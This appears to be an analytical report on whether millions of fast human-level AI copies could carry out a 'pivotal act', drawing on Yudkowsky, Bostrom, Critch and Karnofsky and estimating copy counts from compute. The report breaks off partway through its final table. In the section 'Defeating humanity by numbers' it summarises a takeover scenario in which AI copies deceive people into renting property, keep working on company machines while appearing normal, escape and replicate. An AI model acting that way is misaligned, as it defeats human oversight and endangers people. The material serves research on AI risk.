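# Whether Many Fast Human-Level AI Copies Could Carry Out a Pivotal Act Without Superhuman Intelligence

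## What a pivotal act is, and three ways to exceed a single human mind

In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, a pivotal act is an action that lastingly removes the danger that someone will build a world-destroying AI. Writers usually picture one organisation doing it with the help of its own advanced AI. The idea responds to competition between laboratories. Even if a careful laboratory builds a safe system, a careless one can build an unsafe system a year later, so somebody has to change the situation for every laboratory at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the idea's best-known advocate, thinks this takes thinking that humans cannot do. But a very large number of AIs, none of them cleverer than a capable person, might also do it by running fast and working together.

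The usual definition comes from *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment. It reserves the term for actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The entry dates from 2015, and *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* suggests that most people later picked the term up from context without reading it. The term originally covered any event that settled humanity's long-run fate, including an AI killing everyone. In November 2021, with Yudkowsky's agreement, an editor narrowed it to good outcomes. This change affects estimates of how hard the easiest pivotal act is, because destroying the world looks much easier than saving it and the old definition counted both.

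Arbital keeps the term narrow because, with enough ingenuity, one can argue that almost any useful invention is relevant to AI risk. A cure for cancer, a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and a billion dollars made on the stock market don't count, because none of them changes the danger from AI. Arbital illustrates the threshold with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red ones good and black ones fatal. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, even though more cards would still be dealt, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal.

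One of Arbital's candidate pivotal acts needs no superhuman thinking once it is under way. An AI scans the brains of fifty human researchers and runs the resulting whole brain emulations (working computer models of particular brains) at 10,000 times normal speed, so that each researcher lives through about 27 years in one day. They might still fail to solve the alignment problem, but they could check their work without hurrying while little time passed outside. According to Arbital, that alone changes the odds enough for the act to count as pivotal. The case is less encouraging than it looks, because the AI that did the scanning could also design molecular nanotechnology, so a far more capable mind had already done the hard part. The fifty researchers also had the only fast minds in existence. If every laboratory could run the same emulations, the laboratories would be racing each other again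 at a higher speed.

The most quoted example is to "melt all GPUs", the chips on which developers train and run AI. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), does not propose doing this. In an essay on MIRI's website, he calls it a "mild overestimate" of the power an actual pivotal act would need. Nanomachines that hunted down every GPU on Earth would have to work in a hopelessly complicated open environment, which would make them needlessly hard to align. He uses the example because he thinks every real candidate lies outside what people will politely discuss, and he can disown this one. He also denies that any "weak pivotal act" exists, meaning one that an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform. The example illustrates that a pivotal act's effects must be permanent. Melting the GPUs would qualify if the machines then went on preventing anyone from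 assembling new clusters, whereas bombing every chip factory would not, because the owners would rebuild within a generation.

*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts that humanity needs a large change of course but objects to getting it from a single act by one person, institution or AI system. One reason it gives is that an institution willing to perform such an act does harm just by being willing. That objection would apply as much to a million human-level AI copies under one owner as to one superhuman AI.

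In this report, a human-level AI is one about as able as a skilled human at any work done through a computer, whatever its speed. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, instead sets the bar at the median person. The *Superintelligence Reading Group* notes point out that the term is a little misleading, because a machine that matched people at every skill would in practice far surpass them at many. A copy is one running instance of an AI model, with the same learned parameters as the others. Copying loses nothing and can include memory, so an operator could train one specialist and then start ten thousand copies of it. Serial speed is how fast one copy completes a chain of thoughts in which each depends on the last.

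### Faster, more numerous, or better

*Forms of Superintelligence*, a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguishes three ways for a system to go far beyond a human mind.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but several orders of magnitude faster. A student given a week for a one-hour exam has a smaller version of the same advantage. Bostrom estimates that an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. To the emulation, a dropped teacup would seem to take several hours to fall. It would therefore prefer digital work to anything that involved waiting for objects or people.

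A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing organisation across many fields. A hamburger chain is an everyday version, with different staff running different restaurants and hardly needing to speak to one another. Bostrom's extreme case is MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in every 10 billion is a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's ability, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once.

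A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are compared with chimpanzees. Congenital amusia gives some idea of such a gap. People with the condition can't recognise a simple tune, although their minds otherwise work normally, and presumably listening for longer or getting help from others with amusia wouldn't change that. Bostrom suggests there may be talents that all humans lack in this way.

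MegaEarth is an imperfect guide to what copies could do, because its geniuses come from variation among people, and copies of one model don't vary like that. Every copy would match the best physicist if the model did, but a billion copies of a merely competent model would include no Einstein. Copies may differ in their instructions and in what they have read, but Genewein and colleagues call it an open question how far a uniform group of AIs can gain from working together, since human groups owe much of their strength to having different specialists. Even on MegaEarth, the number of recognised geniuses might not grow in proportion to the population. A commenter on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 5* (2014), notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, observed that the world has perhaps a thousand times as many composers as in Mozart's day but has not recognised a thousand Mozarts.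 The commenter blamed organisation, because attention within a field is limited. Others replied that the easy discoveries had already been made.

In her own notes, Grace compares speed with numbers using the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Adding workers has three disadvantages compared with speeding one up. It helps only if the task splits into parts that can be done side by side, the workers lose effort in communicating, and no single worker gets any quicker. For example, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one would. Grace concludes that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well. She considers one exception, that groups bring together varied knowledge and approaches,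 but mostly sets it aside because one fast mind could try different approaches at different times. That reply is weaker for an AI whose habits of thought don't change between attempts.

### Direct reach, indirect reach and the ceiling

Bostrom distinguishes each form's direct reach, which is what it can do by itself, from its indirect reach, which is what it can do by first building one of the other forms. He holds that indirect reach is the same for all three. Given time, fast minds or a large enough crowd of minds could invent a better mind, and a better mind could make itself fast or numerous. On this view, having a million ordinary copies instead of one brilliant mind affects only how long things take.

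Direct reach is harder to rank. Speed suits long series of steps that must be done in order, while numbers suit problems that break into parts or call for many different skills. Quality would be the most capable "in some vague sense", because it could solve problems that the others could not. One recluse wrote *In Search of Lost Time*, and Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce its equal. Problems beyond a crowd's reach would tend to have many interlocking parts and no intermediate steps that anyone could check separately, and they might require concepts too deep for humans to discover or use. Bostrom's tentative examples are some kinds of strategy and some scientific breakthroughs. A loosely organised crowd could not solve such problems except by "first amplifying its own intelligence".

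Quality seems to be distinct from speed, because being able to follow a procedure is different from knowing which procedure to follow. The discussion under Grace's notes makes this point with the example of a monkey that owns an unlimited computer but doesn't know how to use it to get bananas. This answers the objection that quality reduces to speed because a patient person with enough paper could carry out the steps of any program, including one for a superhuman mind.

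The claim that indirect reach is equal therefore rests on an assumption, namely that fast or numerous minds can build a better one. An intelligence ceiling takes that assumption away. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes such a ceiling as a level that AI's ability cannot cross, as distinct from a limit on how quickly ability grows, and notes that growth might stop well short of the ultimate physical limits. The ceiling that matters for pivotal acts is a low one: no single mind can be made much more able than the best humans. Speed and numbers remain free to grow. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) draws the same consequence from any upper bound, using chess as the illustration. Two players who both play perfectly can differ only in how fast they think and how much information they have. (The paper finds it unlikely that humans are anywhere near such a bound.)

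Under a low ceiling, fast minds can still build more minds, and numerous minds can still design faster chips, so those two forms remain within each other's indirect reach. But no form can reach quality superintelligence any more. Bostrom supposes that a collective could become one large unified mind of superhuman quality if its members were integrated closely enough, and the ceiling has to rule that out too, or it rules out very little. If a pivotal act contains a step that only a better mind could take, a billion copies therefore have only their direct reach and can't get past the step by first inventing that mind. Genewein and colleagues make a similar exclusion for a different purpose. Their yardstick for superintelligence is tens of thousands of human experts working for ten years with 2010 technology, and they note that this would not be enough to build a superintelligence first and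 hand it the task.

Genewein and colleagues discuss one mechanism that might cap AI near the human level, which their co-author Alexander Lerchner proposed and they call the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn from text in which people have already sorted the world into concepts, and they may be able to recombine those concepts but not form new ones. Genewein and colleagues think a model trained on an equally large library of pre-Newtonian science would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity. Such a barrier could hold each AI near the human level while still allowing groups of AIs to exceed it. Overall, they consider a halt near human intelligence unlikely, at least for AI collectives. They also find it hard to deny that billions of human-level systems, each running many times faster than a person, would together amount to superintelligence.

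The low ceiling is an assumption, not a forecast, and AI has already passed the human level in parts of mathematics. Genewein and colleagues' list of results from 2026 includes a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time. The assumption still gives a lower bound on what is possible, because better minds could do anything that human-level minds could.

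### Four inputs a step can lack

It is hard to judge all at once whether many fast minds could directly carry out a whole plan, but easier to judge step by step. Each step has a limiting input, which is whatever the step needs more of to finish sooner. There are four candidates.

| Limiting input | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insight | If someone handed the team the missing idea on a sheet of paper, would the rest be routine? | Arriving at the concept of force when nobody has it |
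| Labour | Would the step finish sooner with twice the workers? | Cataloguing every human protein and its interactions |
| Time | Would the step take just as long with unlimited workers and equipment? | Following patients for years after they take a new drug |
| Physical resources | Would the step finish sooner with twice the machines, materials or energy, and the same workers? | Manufacturing chips |

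Extra copies supply labour, while faster serial speed saves only the time spent thinking. A long derivation and a long drug trial are both limited by time, but a mind running at 10,000 times human speed would greatly shorten the derivation and barely shorten the trial. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about AI research, where digital researchers working at superhuman speed would still have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to build things. A step's limiting input can also change partway through. If a laboratory keeps doubling its workers, for example, they will soon have to wait for microscopes.

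Nobody can apply the test for insight with confidence until someone has had the idea, and people may disagree even then. For example, many regard the discovery of DNA's structure as a stroke of genius, but a commenter on Grace's notes argues that it took only basic competence, since groups around the world were racing to find the structure and anyone with the right tools would have found it within months. If the commenter is right, the discovery was limited by equipment, and many competent AI copies with the same tools could have made it.

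## The argument that human-level thinking is not enough

Yudkowsky thinks that what a pivotal act lacks is insight, and insight of a kind humans can't supply. He makes the case partly in *AGI Ruin* (2022), the essay on MIRI's website, and partly in a long written debate he had in 2021 with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Soon after one developer becomes able to build a world-destroying AI, several others will be able to, and one of them will do it unless something stops them all.
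2. Some of those developers don't want anyone to stop them, and they are about as able as whoever tries.
3. If human thinking were enough to stop them, people could do it now, without waiting for AI.
4. People can't do it now.
5. So stopping them takes thinking beyond human reach.
6. An AI capable of such thinking is dangerous unless its builders have aligned it, so no weak pivotal act exists.

In the essay, Yudkowsky supposes that two years after the first actor can destroy the world, five more will be able to, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. If every large laboratory held back, weaker actors would still catch up later. He told Ngo that the leaders might have between three months and two years to act. A merely harmless AI is no use to them during that time. Yudkowsky points out that a sponge is harmless too, and building one doesn't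 stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later.

He thinks people can't do it now because they have looked for a way and found nothing. He told Ngo that if humans were capable of it, he would be gathering the smartest people left alive and doing it directly. He could think of only one way somebody barely smarter than a human might change the situation, which was to build a friendly AI (one that reliably acts in humanity's interest), and he had already tried to set that up.

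Even if all of this is right about the people now alive, the conclusion doesn't follow, because "human thinking" changes meaning during the argument. At first it means what today's people can do with their existing institutions in the few years they have left. By the end it means what human-level minds could do in any number and at any speed. The fact that people can't do something now is rather weak evidence that human-level minds in general couldn't do it.

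Yudkowsky supplied a useful example himself, though he was making a different point. Asking the 16th century for one mRNA vaccine, he remarked, is not much different from asking it for a huge number of them. Nobody alive then could have made even one. Yet humans did make them some 450 years later, with brains much like those of their ancestors. The 16th century was short of 450 years of work, and at 10,000 times human speed that much thinking takes a little over two weeks. (The instruments, experiments and factories would take far longer, so two weeks is no forecast.)

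A defender can answer that a pivotal act isn't like a vaccine. When Ngo brought up AIs that only write plans for humans to carry out, Yudkowsky joked that he could already build a very safe one, a single line of code telling Ngo to save the world. A plan is worth having only if people couldn't find it themselves, and he thinks the danger comes from how hard the AI has to work to find it. That seems right, but a plan might be hard to find because it requires an idea no human would have, or because it has a hundred thousand parts, each of which a good engineer could work out, and nobody has time to do them all. Only the first kind of difficulty would support Yudkowsky's conclusion. He probably has that kind in mind, since he told Ngo he suspects a pivotal act takes someone noticeably better than a human at nanoengineering, the design of molecular-scale machines. But this is only a suspicion,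 and it concerns a single technology.

Elsewhere in the essay, however, Yudkowsky writes that none of the difficulties on his list would be impossible for ordinary human science, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. He is discussing how to align an AI, not how to stop rivals, but the passage suggests that speed could help. A team running at 100 times human speed would get a hundred years of thinking in one year, which is within the window he allows the leaders. But it would not get unlimited retries. If a failed attempt with a really dangerous AI kills everyone, thinking faster does not give the team another attempt.

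Yudkowsky may have passed over large numbers of human-level AIs because he didn't expect them to be around for long. He told Ngo that the world would most likely spend less than five years with roughly human AI before somebody could make it capable enough to destroy the world. If he is right, there is little point in asking what a million such AIs could do together. But this reasoning doesn't apply if AI capability has a ceiling near human level, because the human-level phase would then never end.

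### Eight billion minds already exist

The best reply on Yudkowsky's behalf is that about eight billion human-level minds already exist, some of them brilliant, and they haven't removed the danger, so it's unclear why a few million more would make the difference.

If the copies were simply more people, adding a million of them to the eight billion already alive probably wouldn't make a pivotal act possible. But those eight billion include people who would oppose the act. Most of the rest are working on other things, and those who care about the danger disagree about what to do. A million copies with the same instructions might all work on one side, which would be hard to get a million people to do at any salary.

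Speed matters more, because a team that thinks 100 times faster than its rivals is no longer on their level, even if nobody in it is cleverer. It would have almost two years to think between a rival's weekly meetings. The three months to two years that Yudkowsky gives the leaders would become 25 to 200 years of thought. No government can gain that speed by hiring. Nor can it hire a thousand people as good as its best physicist, whereas the owner of an AI that good could run a thousand copies.

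Secrecy probably helps least. An owner can cut copies off from the outside world, so they could keep a plan secret when a million employees could not. But data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, and other people will see the effects once the copies begin to act. In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky makes a similar point about burning GPUs, that nobody gets a thousand failed tries because people will notice.

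Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has argued that human-level AIs could defeat all of humanity if there were enough of them, without being smarter than humans. Even if that claim is too strong, what eight billion divided people have achieved at ordinary thinking speed is poor evidence of what a fast, united group could achieve.

The differences don't let the copies think of anything that no human could, and the lead they give lasts only until rivals run fast copies of their own. After that, Yudkowsky's description of the contest is accurate again.

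### Enough power, but not harmless

Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists is at least as much about safety as about whether human-level AIs have enough power to carry one out. An AI is passively safe if it is too weak to do great harm even with the wrong aims. He holds that no AI capable of stopping every dangerous AI project on Earth is passively safe.

One of his reasons is that skills learned for one task carry over to others. A system that learns to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, whether or not its makers wanted that, and a system that can shut down the world's AI projects has most of the abilities it would need to do much greater harm. He compares running such an AI to running a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators actively maintain the properties that keep it stable.

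This argument applies whether the power comes from greater intelligence or from many fast copies. A million fast copies that could find and disable every rival's computers could presumably disable a power grid too, even if no single copy was cleverer than a person. One copy alone might be passively safe because people could catch and stop it, as they usually can with one malicious office worker, but a million together would not be. So if the copies succeeded, they would show that a pivotal act doesn't need superhuman thinking, but their act wouldn't be a weak pivotal act.

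Yudkowsky thinks AI becomes dangerous within the human range of ability. He told Ngo that an AI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but that he was more concerned about one at Einstein's level. He also thinks a pivotal act requires ability above the human range, which implies that there are levels at which a single AI is already dangerous but can't yet carry out a pivotal act. Running many fast copies should lower both thresholds, because a group can do more than any of its members. But it is hard to see why the threshold for a pivotal act would fall below the threshold for danger, as it would have to for a group to carry out the act without being dangerous.

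Great ability in one narrow field does little to show whether an AI could carry out a pivotal act. Arbital describes an AI that can output only machine-checkable proofs of theorems its operators chose in advance. The operators discard each proof after a machine checks it, and learn only that the theorem is provable. This is about as tightly confined as a powerful AI could be, but nobody has thought of an obvious way to save the world with it. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if a single proof could save the world, he would switch to that line of research at once.

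If no AI can be much cleverer than a person, any AI that destroyed the world would have to be a large number of fast human-level copies. Anyone who argues that such a group is too weak to stop the other laboratories therefore has to explain why a rival's group would be strong enough to end the world. Otherwise, the copies would also be too weak to make a pivotal act necessary. One possible explanation is that an attacker needs to succeed only once, whereas a protector has to find every dangerous project and keep finding new ones.

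### Fast uploads, and the question of trust

People close to Yudkowsky have accepted for years that fast minds of human quality could be enough, once they exist. Arbital's fifty emulated researchers have no superhuman abilities apart from their speed. Arbital's list of potential pivotal acts also includes uploading humans and running them at speeds closer to an AI's. On the same list, raising human intelligence until the best people are qualitatively smarter than anyone alive today counts as pivotal, but a widely used gene therapy that brought anyone up to an IQ of at least 120 is only a borderline case. So many more bright people might not be enough, even though fifty very fast ones would be. According to Arbital, the time those fast researchers gain could plausibly make the difference, by itself, between a future with nearly all of its possible value and one with almost none.

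Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, made a more concrete proposal in a comment under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He suggested using AI to build accurate emulations of the best thinkers available and running thousands of very fast copies. The copies would track AI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened, without destroying property on a massive scale.

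Bensinger's version is more relevant if there is a low ceiling on intelligence. The fifty researchers are supposed to work out how to align a superintelligence, and their success would be worth much less if nobody could build one. Watching and intervening, as Bensinger suggests, never requires anything smarter than a person. But he only suggests it in a comment, and he doesn't work out how the watchers would find every project or what they would do if a project's owners refused to stop.

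If fast uploads would have enough power, then so would AI copies of the same ability running at the same speed. An upload comes from a particular person, whose friends and colleagues know something about how that person behaves, whereas a developer trains an AI and has to infer its aims from what it does. Anyone who accepts uploads as a pivotal act has therefore mostly accepted that human-level AI copies would be capable enough, and the main remaining question is whether they could be trusted.

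In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky writes that he would take a powerful AI that carried out the task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, which is a lower standard of trust than many people assume he asks for. He thinks developers are not on course to meet even that standard. Trust is also a problem with uploads. One advocate of uploading as a pivotal act would feel really confident about fewer than ten people, and worries that a person thinking so much faster than everyone else would go insane from loneliness. Others worry that so much power would corrupt whoever had it.

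Apart from the difficulty of creating uploads, a standard objection is that they would come too late, because anyone who can run human minds on computers can already run AI at least as capable, and that AI would soon improve itself far past the human level. If the ceiling on intelligence is low, this objection loses most of its force, because the AI could not get far past the human level.

The ceiling also undercuts a remark Yudkowsky made in September 2021 about fast human minds. He imagined the mathematician John von Neumann able to run some chains of thought at high serial speed, read his own source code and try out branches of himself. Yudkowsky wrote that this von Neumann could very likely turn himself into a strong superintelligence, and that people noticeably less smart might be able to do it as well.

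Yudkowsky is describing self-improvement here, though on its own the remark sounds like a claim that speed and copying can substitute for a better mind. Von Neumann would presumably change something in one branch, keep the change if that branch thought better, and repeat. He would be using speed and branching to make a better mind, and if intelligence were capped at human level, no branch would end up much better than the original. He could still make himself faster or cheaper to run, and a thousand fast von Neumanns would be formidable. But the remark isn't evidence about what they could do without becoming smarter.

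The ceiling makes such minds a little less dangerous too. The dangerous AIs that Yudkowsky lists in the essay include one that can build something smarter than itself on hacked computers and one that can improve itself until it is a threat. A ceiling removes most of the danger from those two. But an AI under the ceiling might still get onto the internet and pay somebody to mix the ingredients for a nanomachine, provided that human-level minds could design the nanomachine.

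### One actor or many

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that nothing able to carry out a pivotal act is passively safe. He sees this as a reason for no single institution to attempt one. He proposes that many institutions each do a part instead, which he calls a pivotal process. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices stands ready to use an electromagnetic pulse to disable any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed, built and installed the parts separately.

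Critch thinks the process would be safer because it would change the world gradually, and easier because it would frighten fewer people. A laboratory that intended to burn everyone else's GPUs would push its competitors to act first with drastic plans of their own. It would also have to employ people who were willing to break into other companies, and its chief executive would have to worry that one of them might steal the AI. Critch admits that coordinating so many actors is very hard and doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

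Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounds gentle only because Critch left it vague. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use on countries that refused. Bensinger welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to ruling out pivotal acts. He guessed that something local and discrete would be necessary either way, and he worried that having many steps and actors makes a plan's flaws harder to spot and fatal delays more likely. He also distinguished a plan that is unlikely to cause harm from one that is unlikely to be followed by harm. For example, when the US drug regulator blocked Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the risk of harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm.

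These replies are strong objections to the immune system as Critch sketched it, but part of that system may need less insight than Yudkowsky assumed. Yudkowsky asked whether Critch had in mind superhuman AIs rewriting the world's systems until nobody could hack them. A commenter on the post who builds hardware and software systems answered that engineers already know how to make systems effectively unhackable. They put the code in memory that nobody can rewrite, leave out any means of running outside programs, and have three separate computers vote on every result. Consumer devices don't work like this because their buyers want other things. If the commenter is right, the main obstacle to securing critical systems is a shortage of labour and money, and human-level copies could supply the labour.

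Detecting rogue AI looks much harder. Another commenter described four possible detectors, all of them bad. An imprecise detector will shut down everyone's computers if it triggers easily and let rogue AIs through if it doesn't. A precise detector that is never updated has to be right from the start about AI that doesn't exist yet. If its makers update it, an attacker can target them or the updates. Extra copies could check each update more thoroughly, but a rival's copies could spend just as much effort looking for vulnerabilities.

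Spreading the work over many actors also changes what human-level copies can contribute. Each government would run its own, so the copies would no longer share one set of aims, and the process couldn't stay secret. The copies would still think fast, but the effort would often have to wait for the slowest government to agree. But most of the parties who would have resisted a single actor would take part, and each could have its own copies inspect the others' designs without trusting anyone else's AI. The remaining opponents would be the countries and companies that refused to join, and somebody would still have to decide what to do about them.

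## How many copies could run, and how fast

A laboratory that can train a human-level AI can also run many copies of it, because training uses far more computing than running does. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token the model learns from, and running takes two per parameter for every token it reads or writes. The computing used to train a model on 20 trillion tokens could therefore run it for 60 trillion tokens. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, estimates that a person's thinking over an eight-hour day is equivalent to 240,000 tokens. At that rate, a forty-year career comes to about 2.4 billion tokens, so 60 trillion tokens would cover 25,000 careers.

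Karnofsky built the best-known estimate on this gap. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, he supposed that a human-level AI arrives around 2036, takes 10^30 operations to train and needs 10^14 operations a second to run. He adapted both figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra on how much computing such an AI would need. The rest is division:

10^30 operations ÷ 10^14 operations per second = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

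If training took a year, the chips that did it could then run about 300 million copies at once. Training in three months would take four times as many chips, which could run 1.2 billion copies. Karnofsky points out that several hundred million copies would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

If the training run is smaller, fewer copies could run. Jacob Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023) forecast that the developer of a leading model in 2030 would have enough computing for 1.8 million years of work at human speed, give or take a factor of five. *How much is 1.8 million years of work?*, a post about that forecast, puts the training run at 10^28 operations, a hundredth of Karnofsky's figure. If each copy worked at five times human speed, the 1.8 million years of work would take 2.4 months.

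### Defeating humanity by numbers

Karnofsky claims that human-level AIs could defeat all of humanity if they all had that goal and worked together. The first few hundred million copies could earn money, for instance by trading on financial markets, and rent chips to run more copies, which might soon bring the total into the billions. They could also look for ways to run more copies on each chip. He compares them to a planet of skilled humans, about as numerous as we are, trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

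The obvious defence is to switch off the servers, so the copies would first need somewhere safe to run. Karnofsky suggests that they could persuade or deceive people into renting property for them, or stay on a company's own machines while appearing to work normally. He doesn't think running only a few copies would help much, because one that escaped could rent computing power and make more copies of itself.

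Several readers objected that the copies wouldn't act together. AIs owned by different companies would have little reason to trust one another, and any method that let them check each other's intentions would probably help their owners check them too. Karnofsky replied that he was only asking what the AIs could do if they shared a goal. The objection is weaker for a pivotal act, because a single owner could run all the copies.

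Another critic asked how the copies would survive after winning. Somebody has to run the power stations, drive the fuel trucks and replace broken machines. The critic thought this would take at least many thousands of human-shaped robots, and more safely a million. Others answered that the AIs could keep running for decades on existing chips and scrap. A pivotal act mostly avoids the problem, because the people who run the power stations would still be there.

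A longer critique accepted that an AI takeover was plausible but doubted that hundreds of millions of copies would be much use at first. Somebody would have to divide up the work for them, and a new product would still need factories, trials and a regulator's approval. Governments would also see the technology coming and compete for it, so the first owner might have sole use of it for only six months to two years. For a pivotal act, these points suggest that an owner with 300 million copies might not find a use for most of them before rivals caught up.

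The population may not grow with each larger training run. By the rule of thumb, the compute used to train a model is enough for it to generate about three times as many tokens as it was trained on. If developers run short of text, they will use additional compute to train larger models, and the compute from each training run will then support better copies but not more of them. Under a low intelligence ceiling, though, enlarging the model would eventually stop improving it, and developers would have good reason to make it cheaper to run instead.

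### What existing chips could support

Karnofsky's training run would take 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times as many as the largest run Epoch AI knows of, which used about 5 × 10^26. The biggest runs have grown about fivefold a year, and at that pace the gap would close in a little under five years. At 40% efficiency, 10^30 operations would occupy about 80 million H100s for a year. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. At the end of 2025, the world had the equivalent of 12 million to 16 million H100s in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

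Running a copy, however, may take less computation than Karnofsky assumed. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in late 2025, takes 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token. At the human pace of 240,000 tokens in eight hours, or a little over eight a second, a copy of GPT-5 would need at most 5 × 10^12 operations a second, a twentieth of Karnofsky's figure.

But today's models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and a person would do much of that work in fewer steps. On programming tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to one million tokens to do what a human does in an hour. A person gets through about 30,000 tokens in that time, so the model needs between three and 33 times as many. At the top of both ranges, a copy working at human speed needs slightly more than Karnofsky's 10^14 operations a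 second.

Epoch AI applied both ways of counting to OpenAI in October 2025. The company had about 480,000 H100-equivalents running models for users, enough to process 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. An estimate based on ChatGPT's message traffic was about 20 trillion, and Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion. That is equivalent to 80 million workers at 240,000 tokens per worker a day, or 2.4 million to 24 million at GPT-5's rate on the METR tasks. The combined estimate was 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method, which divides OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, gives about 100,000.

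The estimate gives the number of workers only for tasks GPT-5 can do, so it would be a count of human-level AIs only if the model could do everything a remote worker does.

Other estimates differ mostly because they define a worker differently. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), from a personal website, puts the worldwide total at 6.8 million. It assumes that each digital employee writes 57.6 million tokens a month, about 12 times Epoch AI's figure for a human, and one of its methods starts from what customers pay AI companies, which may greatly understate what the chips could do. Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates that one H100 can do an hour of expert labour in half an hour, on tasks that models already solve. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site in Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, has the equivalent of nearly 1.5 million H100s, which at that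 rate could do the work of about 3 million experts at once.

### Trading numbers for speed

An operator with a fixed stock of chips can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. One fetch can serve hundreds of copies in about the same time as one, so operators run copies in batches. Each copy also has its own KV cache, a stored record of what it has read so far, which the chip has to fetch separately. Adding copies to a batch slows each copy but raises total output until the chip runs out of arithmetic capacity. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes the same trade-off in a test that replays real programming sessions on different machines.

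Romeo Dean, in *Compute Forecast* (2025), estimated two extremes for a model with 10 trillion parameters running on 1,000 of the specialised chips he expected a leading company to have in 2027. If 440 copies share each chip, 440,000 copies each write 45 tokens a second. If the model is instead spread over groups of ten chips, with ten copies sharing each group, 1,000 copies each write 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy is then 30 times faster, but there are 440 times fewer copies, so total output is about 15 times lower. The first setup can't fit more copies because the chips have no memory left for their KV caches, and the second is limited by the time the chips spend passing data to one another.

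Less extreme speeds sacrifice much less total output. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download. In each step, fetching the parameters takes about 2.9 milliseconds at the efficiency Epoch AI inferred from real tests, and other delays add 5 milliseconds. A small helper model predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them together, so each step yields about three tokens. These figures imply a limit of roughly 380 tokens a second for one copy, even if it is the only one on the rack. Well below that limit, halving the number of copies nearly doubles their speed.

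Faster memory would raise the limit, but it currently holds little data and is expensive. A Cerebras chip moves data about 36 times as fast as the whole Blackwell rack, but it holds only 44 gigabytes. An operator would need 12 chips just to store Kimi's parameters, and Dean estimates that each costs $2–3 million.

### What "50 times human speed" means

Forecasts often assume that AI researchers work 50 times as fast as humans. Ryan Greenblatt's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), which imagines 200,000 copies at that speed, explains the figure. A factor of three comes from an AI working 24 hours a day while a person works eight. (Compared with a 40-hour week, the factor would be over four.) The rest includes gains from better coordination and from handing easy tasks to weaker, faster models. Without those gains, a copy would have to be about 17 times as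 fast as a person while both are working, or 140 tokens a second using Epoch AI's figure for human pace.

That speed is unremarkable. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that leading models were writing about 30 to 60 tokens a second for ordinary customers. Counting the models' longer working day, this is 11 to 22 times human speed, if one token from the model does as much as one token's worth of human thought. Forecasters also disagree about how fast humans think. Dean equates 50 times human thinking speed with 500 words a second, which implies ten words a second for a human, while Epoch AI's estimate is just over six.

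The table uses the round-the-clock definition, so a copy at human speed does in 24 hours what a person does in an eight-hour day. It covers the 3.4 million Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold in GB200 and GB300 systems by the end of 2025. These chips make up about 40% of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that together they could generate 6 billion tokens a second running a model like Kimi K2.6, if each request included 25,000 tokens of input. The last two columns assume that the model needs ten tokens for each token of human thought, roughly the middle of GPT-5's range on the METR tasks.

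| Speed relative to a person | Tokens per second per copy | Copies | Tokens per second with long reasoning | Copies with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.8 | 2.2 billion | 28 | 220 million |
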